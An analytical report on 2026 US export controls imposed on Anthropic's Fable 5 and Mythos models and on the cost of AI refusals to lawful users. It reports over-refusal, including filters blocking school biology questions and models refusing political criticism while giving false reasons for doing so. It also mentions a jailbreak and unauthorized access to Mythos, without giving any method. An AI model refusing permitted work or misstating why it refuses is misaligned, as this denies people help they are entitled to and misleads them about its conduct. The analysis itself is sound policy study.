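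On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Its main sentence, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required Anthropic "until further notice" to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. This included foreigners in the United States, even Anthropic's own employees, unless they were permanent residents. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser, two policy analysts, write that the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model, as opposed to the chips used to train one.

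Lutnick didn't explain the danger in his letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes an account by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a "cyber weapon" work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic disputed this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

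If Anthropic is right, the reported jailbreak gave attackers almost no additional help, so blocking Fable kept little from them. But Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and the Commerce Department published no evidence that outsiders could compare with the company's tests. A jailbreak that exposes only minor flaws might also be a sign that someone could find a worse one. Anthropic said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable, but it expected that someone would eventually find one for some model.

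Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether other models had the same abilities and whether anyone had tested them to the same standard. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the law didn't require them to.

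On June 26 the department let Anthropic restore Mythos to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but its letter left the restrictions on Fable unchanged, as Fortune (2026) reported. Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable, but it presumably returned first because Anthropic knew who would be using it. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

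By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by the company's figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report them and work with the government on future releases. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

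### Whether an answer is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department can send one immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that officials have often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular buyers in China. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was new. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also finds that the letter did not match the regulation Lutnick cited. The regulation concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter also applied to people from other countries, such as a Canadian programmer.

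Export law can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, this counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Whether this covers an AI assistant depends on what the company is considered to have released.

The model's parameters are the easiest case, because they are the technology itself. But Rozenshtein points out that they stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect some of the company's foreign employees but no ordinary users.

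An answer does reach the user, and it might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary for building a restricted item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That could justify a rule against such answers. However, Lutnick's letter named the two models and didn't mention any kind of answer, and most of what people ask Fable has nothing to do with restricted items.

The government's case looks weakest on access to the running model. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't by itself a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable sees a reply but not the parameters or source code. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many of its members thought existing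 law didn't cover it.

The government could answer that access lets people copy a model's abilities through distillation. *Harvard Law Review* compares this with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. With great effort, programmers can sometimes recover the source code from object code, but the deemed export rules don't cover object code. The comparison works well for an ordinary customer but is less convincing for a rival laboratory that sends millions of questions to build a copy.

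The export rules also exempt published technology and software, which gave Anthropic a plausible defence, according to *Harvard Law Review*. Anthropic described Fable as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But none of them could download its parameters, so letting them use the model wasn't the same as publishing it. The exemption better fits an open-weight model or an answer that repeats what is in a textbook.

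On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government. Legion makes software for lawyers in San Jose, and its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable. It accused the department of exceeding its authority under both export law and the law on the president's emergency economic powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

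Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials". Such materials include books and films, and Congress has barred presidents from using those emergency powers to restrict them, partly to protect the free exchange of ideas. A judge who accepted this argument could have protected access to an AI assistant without deciding whether the First Amendment covers its output.

It faced at least two obstacles. Lutnick had relied on a different statute, the Export Control Reform Act, which doesn't contain this limit. The exception is also for materials that already exist, whereas an assistant writes its answer after somebody asks for it. No judge ruled on any of this, because Legion dropped the lawsuit once Anthropic restored access. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that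 without clear rules, every company building on American AI faces the same threat.

### Where the encryption comparison breaks down

Daniel Bernstein needed an export licence in the 1990s to publish his encryption program, much as Anthropic needed one in 2026 to let foreigners use Fable. Both rules concerned foreigners but also affected Americans. Export limits on encryption left weak modes in software that Americans used, and the June order cut American customers off from Fable for 19 days. The stricter filter that followed applied to everyone.

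Alternatives were available in both cases. Foreign companies sold encryption in the 1990s, and Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same flaws that Fable could.

But the government had far more control over Fable than it had over encryption, because Fable is a hosted model that Anthropic could shut off within hours. The argument that restricted technology will leak anyway is therefore much weaker against the June order, at least until an open-weight model is as capable as Fable.

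The free speech argument for an AI assistant also differs from Bernstein's. He had written his program himself and wanted other cryptographers to read it, so judges could ask what he was telling those readers. Anthropic didn't want to publish Fable's parameters, and no human had written its answers. A First Amendment challenge to the June order would probably have relied heavily on users' right to receive those answers, and the courts haven't yet decided how strong that right is.

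In another respect, such a challenge might have been stronger than Bernstein's. His program only encrypted messages, but people use an assistant like Fable to ask about law, medicine, history and almost anything else. The government was worried about help with hacking, but its order also cut off answers on all those other subjects. Even under Salib's more lenient approach, a judge could have asked why the government hadn't restricted only help with hacking.

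## What refusals cost lawful users

A company's own filter does less immediate damage than the June order did, but the harm from wrongly blocking students' questions adds up for as long as the filter runs. The amount of harm matters to the friction position, because a refusal that stops only a few attackers may still be worthwhile if it does very little harm to everyone else.

### A million biology questions

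In an example with invented numbers, people ask an AI assistant one million biology questions, ten of which come from people who mean harm. A filter that catches 90% of the malicious questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop nine malicious questions and about 10,000 harmless ones.

This filter wrongly blocks about 1% of harmless questions, yet more than 99.9% of the questions it blocks are harmless, because malicious ones are so rare. For half of the blocked questions to be malicious, it could wrongly block only about one harmless question in 111,000. Even with a 1% error rate, a student who asks 100 harmless questions has a 63% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once, if the errors are independent.

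Whether it is worth blocking 10,000 harmless questions to stop nine malicious ones depends on what those nine could have led to. Suppose each wrongful block wastes ten minutes, for a total of about 1,670 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. Suppose also that blocking a malicious question has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing a successful attack.

| Deaths in a successful attack | Deaths the filter prevents, on average | Hours wasted per life saved |
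|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009 | 1,850,000 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 18,500 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 185 |

Saving one life takes more hours than two people live in the top row, but only about a month of full-time work in the bottom row, which almost anyone would accept. The same filter with the same error rate could therefore be worth using for epidemics but not for household poisons.

Nobody knows the chance that blocking a question prevents an attack, which depends partly on how much the answer would add to what an attacker could already do. The ten-minute estimate may also be far too low for some users. If a block delays a vaccine, refusing may also lead to deaths.

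### Why Fable 5 flagged caterpillars

When Fable 5 returned on July 1, 2026, users posted screenshots of it declining school-level questions. NDTV Profit reported complaints involving prompts about how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly, what mitochondria are, and the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. The user who asked about mitochondria did get a basic answer, along with a notice that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag safe, routine work. The screenshots show that such blocks happened, but not how often.

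The biology blocks predated Anthropic's dispute with the government, though some users thought the company had weakened the model because of it. Anthropic said in August that a more precise filter would have taken weeks or months longer to build, and that it had preferred to release the model for other uses in the meantime.

Blocking only harmful requests is hard because harmful and helpful biology often begin with the same steps. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic also adds a safety margin by blocking some questions that are very likely harmless but resemble worrying ones. A wider margin blocks more disguised harmful requests, but it also blocks more harmless questions from students.

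The filter can also react to something the user never typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the filter checks everything the model reads, including files, web search results and notes from earlier conversations.

On Anthropic's own apps, a blocked question normally goes to a less capable Opus model. That model can still explain caterpillars, so a schoolchild who asks about them loses very little. The conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back. Programmers who build on Anthropic's models get no substitute answer unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic also charges for some biology requests that its filter blocks before the model writes anything. It says these charges help disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

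### What the published figures leave out

In August Anthropic retrained the filter, which cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the computer security filter in the company's programming tool. Part of that second improvement came from a policy change that let Fable look for software flaws.

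Both figures are relative, and Anthropic gave no starting rate. A cut of 85% could take a false-positive rate (the share of harmless questions that a filter blocks) from 10% to 1.5%, or from 1% to 0.15%. Anthropic said that biology was among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates in September, but gave no number. The launch figure, under 5% of sessions, can't be used as the starting rate because it covers sessions on every subject, most of which presumably had nothing to do with biology, and includes correct blocks.

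The term "false positive" also leaves out many lawful users. Even after the August change, Fable 5 sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. If this happened to a researcher designing a cancer drug, Anthropic wouldn't count it as an error, because the filter was working as intended even though the research was legitimate. Better filters can therefore help the schoolchild without helping the researcher.

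Another way to measure what lawful users lose is to compare Fable and Mythos, which are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. On a test of scientific research, *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2. The second gap is well within the margin of error that Anthropic reported when it ran the test on earlier models. The safeguards therefore seem to make the model slightly less capable at general work. But these average scores don't show how the loss varies between users. A virologist may lose most of the help she wanted, even if a programmer who never works on security loses nothing.

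### Refusals of political criticism

AI models also refuse requests that have nothing to do with weapons. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions on users' posts, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* in July 2026. Researchers asked each of ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical poems criticising leaders and governments in ten places. The models refused 34% of the requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, where the authorities punish such criticism, and 14% of those about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States.

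The researchers sent every request in English from an Australian internet address, so none of the restrictive laws applied to the person asking. In one refusal, Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes refused on the grounds that it couldn't make protest material about any political leader, but it made every flyer the researchers requested about Donald Trump and King Charles.

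The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Taiwan was an exception: it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places despite its free speech protections. The board couldn't tell what caused the overall difference. In *An Export We Don't Want*, an account of the research, board member Suzor thinks careless development could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship. Training data is another possible cause. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a separate study that asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It replied in English that people generally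 don't consider China one, and in Chinese that the answer depends on the definition.

The Oversight Board's study says little directly about technical knowledge. It included no questions about chemistry, biology or computer security, and a protest flyer contains no weapons instructions. The researchers also switched off the cloud providers' extra filters, so they measured behavior the models learned in training, whereas a separate filter caused the caterpillar problem. The 34% therefore shouldn't be counted as part of the burden that withholding weapons instructions from attackers places on lawful users.

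The study gives indirect reasons to distrust a company's general assurance that its model's refusals are about safety. A model can learn to refuse in a pattern its developer may never have chosen, and then give users a confident but false reason for it. Someone would have to run a similar comparison on scientific questions to learn whether models also refuse those unevenly, for example by refusing more questions about diseases that mostly affect certain countries.

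The study also offers some evidence that a model can be open about politics and still cautious about violence. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast never refused to criticise a government, yet they refused 72% and 73% of requests for material that justified or depicted violence against one. Every other model refused more than 90% of those requests, so permissiveness on the two subjects may be connected.

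### Whether companies should lean towards access

Jacob Mchangama, who runs the think tank The Future of Free Speech, and other writers argue that AI companies should lean towards answering lawful requests. People increasingly use assistants to find and understand information, so a few companies' refusals can limit what many people learn. The Oversight Board adds that other businesses build products on these models, so a refusal can spread to products whose users don't know which model they are using.

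When Copilot declined to summarise reports about the war in Gaza, El Touny tried ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, which all complied. The usual reply to complaints about refusals is that users can switch in this way, but she points out that some people have only one assistant available at work or in their country. She would have preferred a warning about graphic content or an age check to a refusal. Those measures suit upsetting material, but they wouldn't help with a weapon design, because a warning doesn't stop anyone from using what they read.

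Companies have their own reasons to be cautious. El Touny mentions lawsuits and damage to their reputation, which make refusing easier than taking a risk. Helping somebody carry out a massacre could ruin a company, which is far worse than annoying customers by refusing too much. The danger itself is another reason for caution. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had found cases in which people could have been using its systems to work towards biological weapons, although some outsiders were sceptical.

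Competition pushes companies to refuse less, but it helps some users more than others. Many people ask school-level questions, and some of them threatened to cancel their subscriptions in July. Anthropic fixed much of that problem within about five weeks. Professional biologists are fewer and ask riskier questions, and in August Anthropic was still limiting them to its Opus models while it set up a way to vet them.

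### Who qualifies for graded access

Anthropic has developed graded access further in computer security than in any other field. In October 2026, it described three levels of access for security professionals in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, and acknowledged that its ordinary models block most security work.

Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 with the safeguards for different levels on ten tasks, trying each task five times. Each task requires planning and carrying out a multi-stage cyber operation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results.

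| Access | Who can get it | Attempts blocked, of 50 | Attempts completed, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Anyone | 50 | 0 |
| Defense | Security teams, open-source maintainers, individuals with a record of reporting flaws | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team | Security testing firms, and company or government teams that simulate attacks | 0 | 34 |

Most of these blocks were presumably intentional, since the tasks resembled attacks. They show how much an assistant's usefulness depends on the user's access level. Individual researchers can't currently get Red Team access, however skilled they are. A freelancer hired to test a hospital's network may therefore have a much less useful assistant than a large firm doing the same job.

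The highest level, Specialized Access, is for a small group of organisations that test systems such as power grids and the software that flies aircraft. Anthropic and the US government review each applicant together.

Vetting for biology also depends heavily on institutions. OpenAI requires applicants to prove their identity and their connection to an organisation, and their research must fit that organisation's mission. A student might get access through a university that applies, but an independent biologist has no organisation to apply through. Researchers in poorer countries may have a harder time still. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, though the company said it was working with the government to add foreign partners. Earlier that year, it had extended its security programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries,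 so it does not always exclude foreigners. But a virologist facing an outbreak outside the United States can't wait indefinitely for an American agency to approve access.

Lawful users excluded from a more capable model lose measurable security benefits. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software, which anyone may use, between April and October. The two searches differed too much to compare directly, but the partners' own systems clearly got a great deal of attention. A small company outside the programme must protect itself with a weaker tool, even though attackers may consider it an easier target.

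Checking that users belong to an institution keeps out strangers with invented credentials, but it doesn't reliably show good intentions. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters worked at an army laboratory and would probably have passed such a check. These checks are therefore best at stopping outsiders, including many harmless ones.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these decisions. It announced in June that it would start its own drug programmes, and it has since built a biology laboratory, which a spokesperson said was not specifically for drug discovery. Meanwhile, its most capable public model declined professional questions about drug development. Nothing suggests that Anthropic is using its safeguards to hold back other drug developers, and the vetting programme is meant to give such researchers access to the model. Still, an outside body could make these decisions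 without this conflict of interest.

### What vetted users give up

The reader in Volokh's lockpicking example doesn't have to tell anyone why he wants the book, but an applicant for graded access must give a name, an employer and a purpose, and usually let the company keep a record of the conversations. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

When an AI provider keeps conversations for 30 days, a drug company's unpublished research or a security firm's list of its clients' weaknesses stays on the provider's computers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* also raises concerns about government access, noting that a White House order on sharing new models before release uses the same 30-day period. The match is weak evidence, because the order covers models, not customers' conversations. Still, keeping conversations creates records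 that the provider could hand over.

Anthropic has designed a system that would let businesses store the data on cloud servers they control, where their own staff would do any human review by default. Until the system is ready, some customers with existing agreements that Anthropic will keep none of their data may continue under them. Large organisations are more likely than lone researchers to have such agreements or the means to run their own storage, so privacy may end up as unevenly distributed as access.

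### How vetted access leaked

In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to about 40 companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, but not to the public. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location using information that hackers had taken from another company. They reportedly didn't use the model for attacks, but they still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating.

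David Lindner, head of information security at the software firm Contrast Security, said a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must have got in, but one break-in by hobbyists isn't enough evidence for that.

A simple calculation supports his more modest claim. If 1,000 people have access and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of giving an outsider access, the chance of a year without a leak is 37%. With 5,000 people, it is less than 1%. Admitting more students, freelancers and foreign laboratories would make graded access fairer but also make leaks more likely.

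This kind of leak does less lasting damage than a leaked file. The chat group could use the model but, as far as anyone has reported, didn't obtain its parameters, so Anthropic could shut the group out once it found out how the group got in. The harm depends largely on how long that takes. A company that detects intruders within hours can admit many more people at the same risk than one that learns about them from a journalist.
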